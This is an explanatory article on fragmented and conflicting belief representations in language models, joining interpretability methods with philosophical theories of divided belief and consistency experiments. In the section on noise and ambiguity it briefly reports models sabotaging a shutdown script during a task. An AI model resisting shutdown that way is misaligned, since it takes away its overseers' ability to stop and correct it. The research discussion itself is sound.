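# Fragmented and conflicting belief representations inside a single language model

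## What conflicting representations in a language model are

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. To find out how a model treats a factual claim, one can ask it directly, give it a task whose answer depends on the claim, or inspect the numbers inside the network while it processes the claim. The results can disagree. A model may answer "true" when asked about a claim, then solve a problem as if the claim were false. Or, partway through processing a true sentence, the network may be in a state typical of false ones and still produce the right answer. In such cases the model has conflicting representations of the claim.

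"Representation" is a loose word here. What researchers find in the first instance is a *truth-related encoding*, a pattern in the network's internal activity from which they can read off whether a claim is true or false. Whether such a pattern amounts to a *belief*, the attitude of taking a claim to be true, is a further question, and the answer depends partly on what one thinks belief is. (Some philosophers hold that human minds are fragmented, so that one person can have contradictory beliefs and act on each in different circumstances.)

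### One sentence through the network

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) follows the tokens of "Michael Jordan plays" through a network that predicts the next token. The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, the open model from Meta that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies.

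The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The *residual stream* is the resulting running total of the original token's vector and all the updates so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

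Each layer makes two updates. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and adds in a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted accordingly. A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as two additions. Slightly simplified, with *x* for the vector at one position:

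*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

new *x* = *x*′ + feedforward(*x*′)

In the basketball example, one head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward networks there combine the two names into a pattern for the athlete and add related patterns, including one for playing basketball. Another head carries that pattern to the last position, "plays". After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at that position by a fixed *unembedding matrix* to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. "Basketball" gets a high probability. The process from input text to a probability for each possible next token is called a *forward pass*. To produce a longer text,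 the software picks a token, appends it and runs another pass.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, in this layout, the prediction depends only on the last vector at the last position, so information about a claim can sit at other positions or in earlier layers without ever reaching it. For Llama 3 70B, a larger relative of the model above, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier positions that feed the prediction at the 101st token (8 heads times 80 layers times 100 positions), and nothing in the design forces all of these links to carry the same verdict on a claim.

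Researchers measure a model's verdict by asking it whether a statement is true or false and comparing the probabilities of the two answers as its next word. If "True" gets 0.57 and "False" gets 0.03, the score for "True" is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.03) = 0.95. This score leaves out the remaining 0.40, which went to other words, so it needs to be read with some care. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, excluded a condition from the statistical comparisons when the model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answers combined. He also added up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings and averaged over both orders of the options, "true or false" and "false or true", because the order alone can shift the result.

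Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. A *base model* has only learned to continue text; *post-training* turns it into an assistant. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so every conversation uses the same ones. The preceding text differs between conversations, and the attention heads feed it into each new prediction. An *instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, and a *persona* is a character whose views and manner the model adopts there or has acquired in training. Two instances of the same model can therefore answer the same question differently without any change to the weights.

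### The measuring tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. For truth, the researcher runs many statements with known truth values through the model, saves the residual stream at one layer (usually at the final token, where attention has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence), and fits a set of weights *w* that separates true from false. Poulis and colleagues use the formula

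probability of "true" = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*),

with *h* for the activation and μ for the average activation in the training set. A probe that works might return 0.97 for "The city of Paris is in France." The probe is a separate model and never receives the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein liken it to a brain scan from which someone tries to infer whether a person believes what they are thinking about.

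The weights *w* also define a *truth direction*, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Herrmann and Levinstein draw statements as dots in two dimensions, with an arrow running from the false ones to the true ones. "Paris is in France" should be further along the arrow than "Paris is in Japan".

*AUROC* measures how well a score ranks true statements above false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because only the order counts, a probe that gives every true statement 0.3 and every false one 0.1 has an AUROC of 1, even though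 all its scores are below 0.5. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still give misleading individual scores, such as 0.3 for a true statement.

A *lens* translates an intermediate layer's activations into words and needs no labelled statements. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the simplest kind, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to those activations, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens applies a learned correction first. *Verbalizable Representations* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. When Claude processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

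Probes and lenses only observe the model. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a component to see how the output changes. If a researcher erases the information that a subject is singular and the model then starts to choose plural verbs, it had been relying on that information. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. Laubrock took the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones, added it at the last position of the prompt, and measured how far the answer moved towards "True". A similar method replaces one pattern with another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changed its answer from 8 legs to 6.

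Interventions also have limits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when a researcher removes a component, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the removed component was doing nothing. A large effect shows that a component matters, but not what it was doing.

### Decodable, used, said, believed

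Four things are easy to confuse: the information a researcher can decode from a model, the information the model uses, its statements, and its beliefs.

Laubrock's experiment with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", shows that a model's answers can fail to reflect information that researchers can decode from its internal representations. In all six base models he tested, probes scored at or near the maximum at recovering whether these statements were true. Several of the models answered the true-or-false question poorly, but post-training corrected their answers. A prompt can also create a similar gap deliberately. *What do your logits know?* cites work in which lenses picked up facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal.

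Information that can be decoded from a model may also play no part in the behaviour being studied. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of smaller features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only in the probe and 1% for random features. The experiment covered one model on one task, with instructions to answer wrongly, and the finding concerns the individual features in a probe's direction more than the direction as a whole. It still shows that a probe's reliance on a feature is not enough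 to conclude that the model relies on it.

Models can also use information that probes recover poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

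A claim that a model uses a representation should also specify the task. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, offered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks depend on the passage's language, but the swap affected only the first two. For this sort of reason, *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines talk about representation, distinguishes information that is present, information in a form the system could use, and information it does use.

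What a model says, meaning the text it outputs, depends on its instructions, its persona and chance, as well as on any encoding of truth. For example, if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.95 and "False" the remaining 0.05, software that picks answers at random according to those probabilities will print "False" about one time in twenty.

Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that theories of representation have largely converged on requiring that an internal state carry information about something and that the system use that information. They add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, unlike a mere link in a causal chain. Belief requires more than representation, though people disagree about how much more. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be used by the model, mostly accurate, coherent across logically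 related sentences and uniform across subjects. Others, including Cappelen and Dever, would attribute beliefs based on conversation alone, without examining the network's internals.

### An invented record

The record below is invented so that we have one fixed case to reason about. It concerns one imaginary model with 32 layers and one true claim, "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum."

| Reading (invented) | Probability that the claim is true |
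|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.95 |
| Task that depends on the claim | 0.40 |
| Probe at layer 8 | 0.15 |
| Probe at layer 24 | 0.92 |
| Direct question after a long role-play | 0.20 |
| Direct question in another language | 0.60 |

The task might be to say whether an astronaut floating in open space can hear another astronaut shout when their radios are off. The reading of 0.40 is then the share of probability on "No", the answer that follows if the claim is true. The layer-8 probe, the layer-24 probe and the direct answer can all come from one forward pass. The other three readings need their own prompts, and the one after the role-play comes from a different instance, late in a conversation in which the model has been playing a character. The model's weights are the same for all six readings.

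The six figures are not fully comparable, because four are shares of next-word probability and two are outputs of separately trained classifiers. Even the next-word figures are open to an objection from Keeling and Street, reported by Millière and Buckner, that a word's probability is not itself a degree of confidence in a proposition and that there may be no sound way to convert it into one.

Probes on a real model show a similar gap with negated sentences. The claim about sound is also negated, since it contains "cannot". Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about cities and tested them on the negated versions. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes systematically classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both plain and negated sentences.

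A record like this leaves three questions open. The first is whether any of the readings is the model's real belief. The readings of 0.95 and 0.92 are right about the physics, but that is not a reason to choose either one, because a model's belief might be wrong. We need some other reason to choose a reading, or a reason to say that the model has no such belief.

The model's beliefs might be divided into *compartments*, bodies of information that it stores or updates separately from the rest. If so, 0.95 and 0.20 may both be accurate, each for its own compartment. The difference could also arise from a single store of information that different prompts draw on unevenly.

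Whether the model was honest depends on what it believed at that moment and whether it was speaking for itself. If it states after the role-play that sound travels through a vacuum, the statement could be a mistake, a lie, or a line that belongs to the character.

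## Theories on which one mind can hold contradictory beliefs

Much of the philosophical work on divided belief goes back to a mistake about the layout of Princeton, New Jersey. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), describes three things that he used to believe about the town:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The nearby railway runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

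He used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. He could hold all three because he never used them all together. His beliefs, he says, were broken into overlapping *fragments*, and different ones were active in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railway was in another, and the belief that they were parallel was in both. Once he put the fragments together, he immediately concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

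Lewis used the example in a dispute about logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other sentence, so anyone who believed a contradiction and everything that follows from it would believe everything. Some logicians wanted to avoid this by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis was inclined to keep the classical rules within each fragment. He proposed that a sentence is true according to a person's beliefs if and only if it is true according to at least one fragment. Leaving out the "roughly", his two fragments were:

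*F*₁: the street runs east–west; the two are parallel; so the railway runs east–west.

*F*₂: the railway runs north–south; the two are parallel; so the street runs north–south.

He therefore believed that the street ran east–west (from *F*₁) and also that it ran north–south (from *F*₂). He did not believe that it ran both ways, because neither fragment contains that conjunction. In general, someone can believe *p* and believe *q* without believing "*p* and *q*" if no single fragment contains both. Lewis also accepts a stricter standard, on which a person believes only what every fragment contains. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel, and had no belief about which way either ran.

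A list of someone's beliefs does not show how those beliefs are divided. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, imagines a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that they are parallel. Magellan sometimes gives directions that fit the first two beliefs, treating the streets as perpendicular, and sometimes directions that fit the third. Lewis's beliefs conflicted in the same way, but he always treated his two routes as parallel and was divided over which way they ran. We can only tell the two cases apart by looking at which beliefs each man uses together.

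### Several maps instead of one

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker developed the view that a person can be in several belief states at once, each a coherent picture of the world, and believes something if any one of those states entails it. Elga and Rayo explain in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) that this lets us call each of a person's actions rational given the state that guides it, even if no single state guides them all.

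In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan compares belief, on the usual view, to a single map by which a person steers. On the fragmented view, which he defends, the person has an atlas and uses different pages for different purposes, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. Egan rejects the seemingly simpler option of a single map that contains contradictions, because it gets the behaviour wrong. Lewis behaved sensibly in Princeton, following one consistent map in some situations and another in others. He did not act like someone who thought the town's geometry was impossible, and it is hard to say what such a person would do.

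Some of Egan's cases involve no contradiction, only information that a person has but that isn't available when needed. Lucille cannot answer "What was the name of the youngest von Trapp child?", but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says yes. A friend of Egan's lost power during a storm and, unable to watch television, went upstairs to check email on a computer that also needed power.

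Fragments can also be active at the same time. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which a strong chess player, Ron, gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while playing his own game well. We need one set of beliefs about strategy to explain his moves and another to explain his advice. So we have to say which behaviour each fragment guides, as well as which fragments are active at a given moment.

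A simple way to write this down comes from Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*. Their *access tables* list *elicitation conditions*, the situations in which a person has to answer or choose, and next to each one the information that is immediately available there. Here is a table for Lewis, using the behaviour that Egan imagines for him:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
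|---|---|
| On Nassau Street, someone asks which way is north | The street runs east–west; the railway is parallel to it |
| On the train, someone asks which way is north | The railway runs north–south; the street is parallel to it |
| Beside either one, someone asks the way to the other | The two are parallel |

The table can also be used to predict what a person will do, given some information about what they want. Elga and Rayo fill each row with probabilities and propose that a person in condition *c* should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities in row *c*. Suppose Lewis wants to walk north from Nassau Street, and succeeding has a utility of 1 for him and failing 0. If he gives "the street runs east–west" a probability of 0.95 while he is standing on it, turning off the street has an expected utility of 0.95, so he turns off. If he gives it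 a probability of 0.05 while he is on the train planning the same walk, he plans to walk along the street instead.

The conditions in the table's left-hand column are essential. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks out thin, bearded men in line-ups, but who confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness might pick out beardless men and help to draw bearded ones. Both could be described as believing that the criminal had a beard and also believing that he had none. The table distinguishes them because it records which belief guides each witness in which task.

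Elga and Rayo think it appropriate to attribute a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour and reactions that people ordinarily associate with that belief, whereas Stalnaker says that one row is enough. On Elga and Rayo's view, there may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether the witness believes the criminal had a beard, even though we know exactly what she will do. They are also neutral about what produces the pattern. Two rows might draw on two memory systems, or on one system that responds differently to different questions.

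### Fragments as separate stores

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that human memory stores beliefs in many fragments, which are data structures the mind can access independently. Contradictory beliefs in the same fragment set off a revision, but those in different fragments may persist. The mind normally updates one fragment at a time, and it may keep copies of the same belief in several. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue against a picture they call the Web, in which a person keeps all beliefs in one database, without duplicates, and adjusts the whole to keep it consistent whenever one belief changes.

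They draw three predictions from this. People should very often hold contradictory information. What people recall should depend heavily on context, even on features irrelevant to the task. The beliefs with the most copies should be the hardest to change, and they think these are flattering beliefs about oneself, such as that one is a good or intelligent person.

Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and experimenters then ring the bell in a second room without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When they bring the dog back to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The same thing happens in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the training in the second room did not change the fragment from the first. The returning response suggests that the old association survived, but a single memory that included the room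 as a cue might also produce it.

As evidence for contradictory beliefs, Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it had not. After a ten-minute distraction, participants answered questions about the fire. Over 90% of them could recall the correction, but 90% still referred to the paint or the gas, for example by attributing the toxic fumes to "burning paint". Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that participants stored the original report with the causes of the fire and stored the correction somewhere else, so that different questions brought up different fragments. The experiment clearly shows that a correction can fail to change inferences that depend on the original claim. It is weaker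 evidence that the two were stored separately, because the correction gave participants no other explanation of the fumes, and they may have used the only one they had.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed an unfamiliar quantity, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and a delay of three weeks increased the benefit. The errors in the two guesses must have been partly independent, as we would expect if each guess drew on different information. But Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, point out that guesses about unfamiliar topics may not be beliefs.

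A theory of separate stores should explain how the mind selects one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that fragments have headings, usually places. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, a reminder of the café should help you recall it. If the search for a heading fails, the mind tries another feature of the situation, then a recently used fragment, and finally the largest one. They also propose that when two contradictory fragments become active together, the mind merges them and either deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. Lewis's correction of his map of Princeton fits this description.

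A memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues supports their view that the reminder determines which store the mind updates. Participants learned a list of twenty objects and later learned a second list. If the experimenters reminded them of the first list just before teaching the second, and taught both in the same room, participants later recalled many objects from the second list as belonging to the first, but not the reverse. Without the reminder, they made fewer errors and made both kinds equally often. We would expect this pattern if the reminder reopened the memory of the first list and the new objects were added to it.

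Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe these principles as speculative and suspect that the truth lies between their view and the Web. They also identify databases partly by how the mind can access them. They see no important difference between two databases that the mind opens one at a time and a single database that it can only ever read half of. They say they have no idea how to find out whether a failure of access comes from a poor search or from how the mind has organised the information. So even their claim about separate stores is mostly a claim about access and updating.

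### How often people contradict themselves

Sommer and Lombrozo tried to catch people holding inconsistent beliefs at one time. In their first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Some participants saw the questions in this order, in which the conflict is hard to notice until the end. Others saw them in reverse, so the relevant facts were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about whales and hair. Inconsistent answers came from 20.5% of participants in the first order and 8% in the reverse order. Participants could answer "I don't know", which made guessing less likely, and the researchers never counted a set of answers that included it as inconsistent.

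Inconsistent answers might only mean that people understood a question differently the second time. If you say that all ducks lay eggs and then that male ducks do not, you probably took the first question to be about kinds of duck. A second experiment, with 274 participants, therefore compared whale-type questions with deliberately ambiguous ones like the duck example. It found that 21.9% gave inconsistent answers to the whale-type questions and 37.7% to the ambiguous ones. The researchers then showed people their answers together and asked what had gone wrong. Among those who had been inconsistent, 42% said their own answers were at fault for the whale-type questions, compared with 8% for the ambiguous ones.

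Even on the whale-type questions, 56% of the inconsistent participants blamed the way they had interpreted a question, so 21.9% probably overstates how many had inconsistent beliefs. By Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest count, 8% of participants in the second experiment gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and said that their original answer had been wrong. This rate covers a few selected questions, so it provides little evidence about how much of a person's total knowledge is inconsistent.

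Sommer and Lombrozo do not think fragments are needed to explain these results. If each fragment covers a topic, whales, mammals and hair should all be in the same one, and the mind should have noticed the conflict. If each statement has its own fragment, the word "fragment" explains nothing. They suggest that inconsistency is normal because checking every belief against every other would take far too much computation, and that people correct only conflicts among beliefs they have in mind together. The effect of question order fits this explanation, but it also fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's idea that fragments merge when they become active together. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs, but they do not show whether those beliefs are in separate stores.

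### Four tests for a real fragment

Norby argues that appealing to fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. A defender of fragments might propose the law that if you believe *p*, you will act as if *p* is true whenever the fragment containing *p* is active. If a fragment is active when its beliefs are guiding your behaviour, the law amounts only to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if *p* is true, you are disposed to act as if *p* is true.

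A weaker law would be that someone who believes *p* will, in some circumstances, act as if *p* is true. Norby replies that this is also true of people who do not believe *p*. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth is not gold, but I act as if it is, going along with your description to keep the conversation moving.

The remaining option is to find out what brings each belief into use. Norby thinks this would make fragments unnecessary, because we could make all the same predictions from the facts about memory alone. Those facts also don't seem to match any division into fragments. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind what you know about octopuses but not what you believe about spiders, although both may belong to the same memory system. The abstract of *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes a similar dilemma, in which fragments are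 at risk of being either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

Elga and Rayo accept part of the worry. A table with a separate row for every situation just lists what the person does, so they ask for rows fine enough to capture the person's behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically. This standard is reasonable but leaves much to judgement. We can make the claim that someone has a fragment easier to refute by applying four tests that draw on the theories above. For Lewis, the tests would be as follows.

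1. **Consistency within the fragment.** While he is on Nassau Street, all his answers about directions should fit one map. If he says there that the street runs east–west, that the railway runs north–south and that they are parallel, the proposed fragment does not exist.
2. **Selection by a predictable cue.** We say in advance that being on the street brings up one map and being on the train brings up the other, and then check this on new occasions. If his answers vary at random, or if we have to invent a new cue for every answer, the test fails.
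3. **Reuse in new inferences.** On the street, we ask him something we have not asked before, such as which way Ottawa is or which side of the street gets the midday sun. His answers should follow from the same map. If he only repeats "the street runs east–west", he may have memorised a sentence.
4. **Separate updating.** We show him a compass on Nassau Street and let him correct his map. If he goes on using the old directions on the train until something makes him compare the two, he has updated one map and not the other. If his answers on the train change straight away, the two maps were not separate in this respect.

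The second test avoids circularity because we identify the cue without looking at the behaviour we want to predict. Norby could still say that the cue alone explains the behaviour. The third test addresses this objection. If one cue changes a whole group of related answers together, including answers we did not use to identify the group, then positing a fragment lets us predict something that a list of separate cues for separate memories does not. The octopus and spider beliefs would probably fail this test, since each may have its own cue.

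Someone who passes the first three tests but fails the fourth still has a fragment in Elga and Rayo's sense, though there would be little reason to call it a separate store. Egan adds a reason to expect some separate updating wherever fragments last. If every new piece of evidence went into every fragment, the fragments would become increasingly alike.

None of this fully answers the gold tooth example. A person who is pretending, or just going along with a conversation, can be consistent, respond to a predictable cue and draw new inferences. We can use the four tests to check whether an organised body of information guides someone in some situations. To call that information belief, we need something more, perhaps a condition on how the state arises, as Norby suggests, or a wider role in the person's life.

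### Cases that look similar

Uncertainty can also make a person's answers change, but someone who is unsure which way a street runs should hesitate, or accept similar odds wherever we ask. The witness was confident both times. If a person assigns a claim a probability of 0.95 in one condition and 0.05 in another, the average of 0.5 wrongly represents them as unsure, when they are confident in each condition.

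Suppose an author gives each of the 100 claims in a book a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In this case, known as the preface paradox, the author seems to believe every claim in the book and also that at least one of them is false. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, denies that any rational beliefs in the case are inconsistent. Either way, the probabilities come from one coherent state, so an apparent contradiction between all-or-nothing beliefs does not by itself show that there are two fragments.

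If someone changes their mind, what they learned or thought about in between should explain the later belief. If the old answer returns as soon as the old situation does, with no new evidence, their beliefs are more likely to be divided. It is therefore more informative to ask again in the original situation than to ask only once before and once after the situation changes. Sometimes the conflict is visible without this step, as with Ron, who plays well and advises badly at the same time.

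*In-between belief* is a broader idea than fragmentation. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, uses the term for cases in which it is not quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it. One of his later examples, which Elga and Rayo discuss, is Juliet, who argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous judgements of people are systematically racist. Two coherent bodies of information may guide these reactions, or the reactions may just be a mixture. "In-between" allows for both, while calling Juliet's beliefs fragmented means claiming that there is a structure we can find.

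Fragmentation is hardest to separate from a failure to recognise the same claim in other words. Someone might agree that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and deny that it boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, because they do not know how to convert between the scales. They have to learn a new fact about the scales before they can see the conflict, whereas Lewis only had to think of his three beliefs together. How sharp this difference is depends on what the objects of belief are taken to be. If the two sentences about water express the same proposition, the person has access to it in one form and not in the other, and Elga and Rayo can treat this as one more difference between rows. It still makes sense when testing for fragmentation to check that the person understands both wordings, as Sommer and Lombrozo did by asking people what had gone wrong.

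### What each theory would count as a fragment in a language model

For Lewis and Stalnaker, a fragment in a model would be a coherent picture of some part of the world that guides its answers in some situations. The invented model gives "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum" a probability of 0.95 when asked directly and 0.20 after a long role-play. The 0.20 would be a sign of a fragment if, after the role-play, the model also answered that astronauts can hear each other shout in open space and that an explosion in orbit would be audible on a passing ship, but a single wrong answer would not be enough.

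On the accounts of Egan and of Elga and Rayo, we would also record which prompts and tasks make the model use each picture. The direct question, the astronaut task, the question in another language and the question after the role-play could each be a row of an access table. The two probe readings could not be rows, because a layer is not a situation in which the model has to answer or choose something, but they may help explain a row's contents. A model could fit such a table without storing the information in separate places.

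Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account would require the model to have bodies of information that can be accessed and changed independently. Correcting a claim in one conversation is a poor test of whether they change independently, because the correction leaves the weights unchanged and will not carry over to a new conversation even if the model has only one store. A better test would be to correct the claim by further training in one setting and then check whether the answers in the other setting change too. Whether a fragment found in any of these ways is also a belief depends on further criteria, such as the accuracy and coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

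## Asking for the same belief in different ways

To fill in an access table for a language model, researchers need several situations in which it has to answer or choose. They can ask whether a claim is true, ask how probable it is, offer a bet on it, or give the model a decision that depends on it. They can also have the model produce an answer and then ask it separately whether that answer is correct. None of these tests requires examining the network's internals. If the model has a single view of the claim, its responses should be consistent.

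For a settled fact, such as that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, this just means that every answer treats it as true. Uncertain claims allow a finer comparison. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to the claim that a particular patient has chronic kidney disease, and then faces three decisions:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
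- Screen the patient or not, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy person.

For anyone who cares only about the average result, the bet and the screening choice are the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/5. The average loss is 4*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is also better when *p* is above 1/5. In general, odds of *r* to 1 match a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). At *p* = 0.25, the model should screen the patient and accept the bet.

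If the model states a probability of 0.25 but declines the bet, it may have two conflicting beliefs about the patient. But we have to rule out more ordinary explanations before counting the mismatch as evidence of fragmentation.

### Noise, ambiguity and misread instructions

When a model answers two wordings of a question differently, the simplest explanation is chance, since the software picks tokens at random. Researchers can test for this by repeating each wording several times and checking whether the answers vary more between wordings than between repetitions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses, asking for the probability of a condition in a plain prompt and again in a prompt that announced a scoring rule. The new wording changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repetition did, but it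 changed Llama-4 Scout's substantially more. They also asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that one answer could not influence the other.

Even answers to one fixed wording can differ for reasons other than conflicting beliefs. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) name two such reasons, ambiguity and indifference, in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. As an example of ambiguity, they discuss an experiment in which models had to solve a series of problems and also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, but most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority. A model can also be indifferent. If it has to choose which country's citizens to save, it will name a country even if it has no preference. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose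 it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that had high stakes or a clear answer. Models could reply freely and say they were unsure, much as Sommer and Lombrozo let people answer "I don't know". Graham's team asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the replies into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold at once. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models held an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. GPT-4.1 contradicted itself much more after training on insecure code, and gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. It had also become worse at mathematics, but other narrowly trained versions that had not lost mathematical ability still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models.

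These results suggest that narrowly trained models, which researchers often use as test subjects, are a poor guide to how often ordinary models contradict themselves. The measure compares only repeated answers to the same wording of a question, so it would miss a model that always gave one answer to one wording and the opposite answer to another.

A model may also misunderstand the task or be unable to do it. Researchers can check for this with a version of the task in which the right probability is obvious, such as a bet on a fair coin. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, and tests whether the model stays consistent with its choice as the text goes on. In the experiments, size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training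 on code and mathematics helped.

### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often models contradict their own answers in this way. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so they often had the model write one correct and one incorrect answer and then judge both. On other tasks, they shuffled the order of the options.

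GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 79.1% and the open model Alpaca-30B in 59.9%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on factual questions, but only 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a target. The low puzzle score may reflect weak arithmetic more than conflicting beliefs about the same sum. Li and colleagues raised Alpaca-30B's consistency to over 90% by training it on its own consistent pairs of answers. These models are all old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the inconsistency is a reason not to treat a model's answer to a true-or-false question as its view.

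### Stating a probability and betting on it

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found large mismatches between models' stated beliefs and their actions. They gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained a probability for each event, either from the next-token probabilities of "T" and "F" or by asking for a number. They then told the model the market's probability and had it bet up to $100.

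A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 45% should bet on "Yes", whatever the size of the bet. No model in any setting bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Most of the models understood how to bet, since all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when given a fair coin and a market probability of 25% or 75%. The bets were not random either. When Pal and colleagues changed how the model should value its winnings, the directions of its bets in the two versions had a correlation of about 85–90%.

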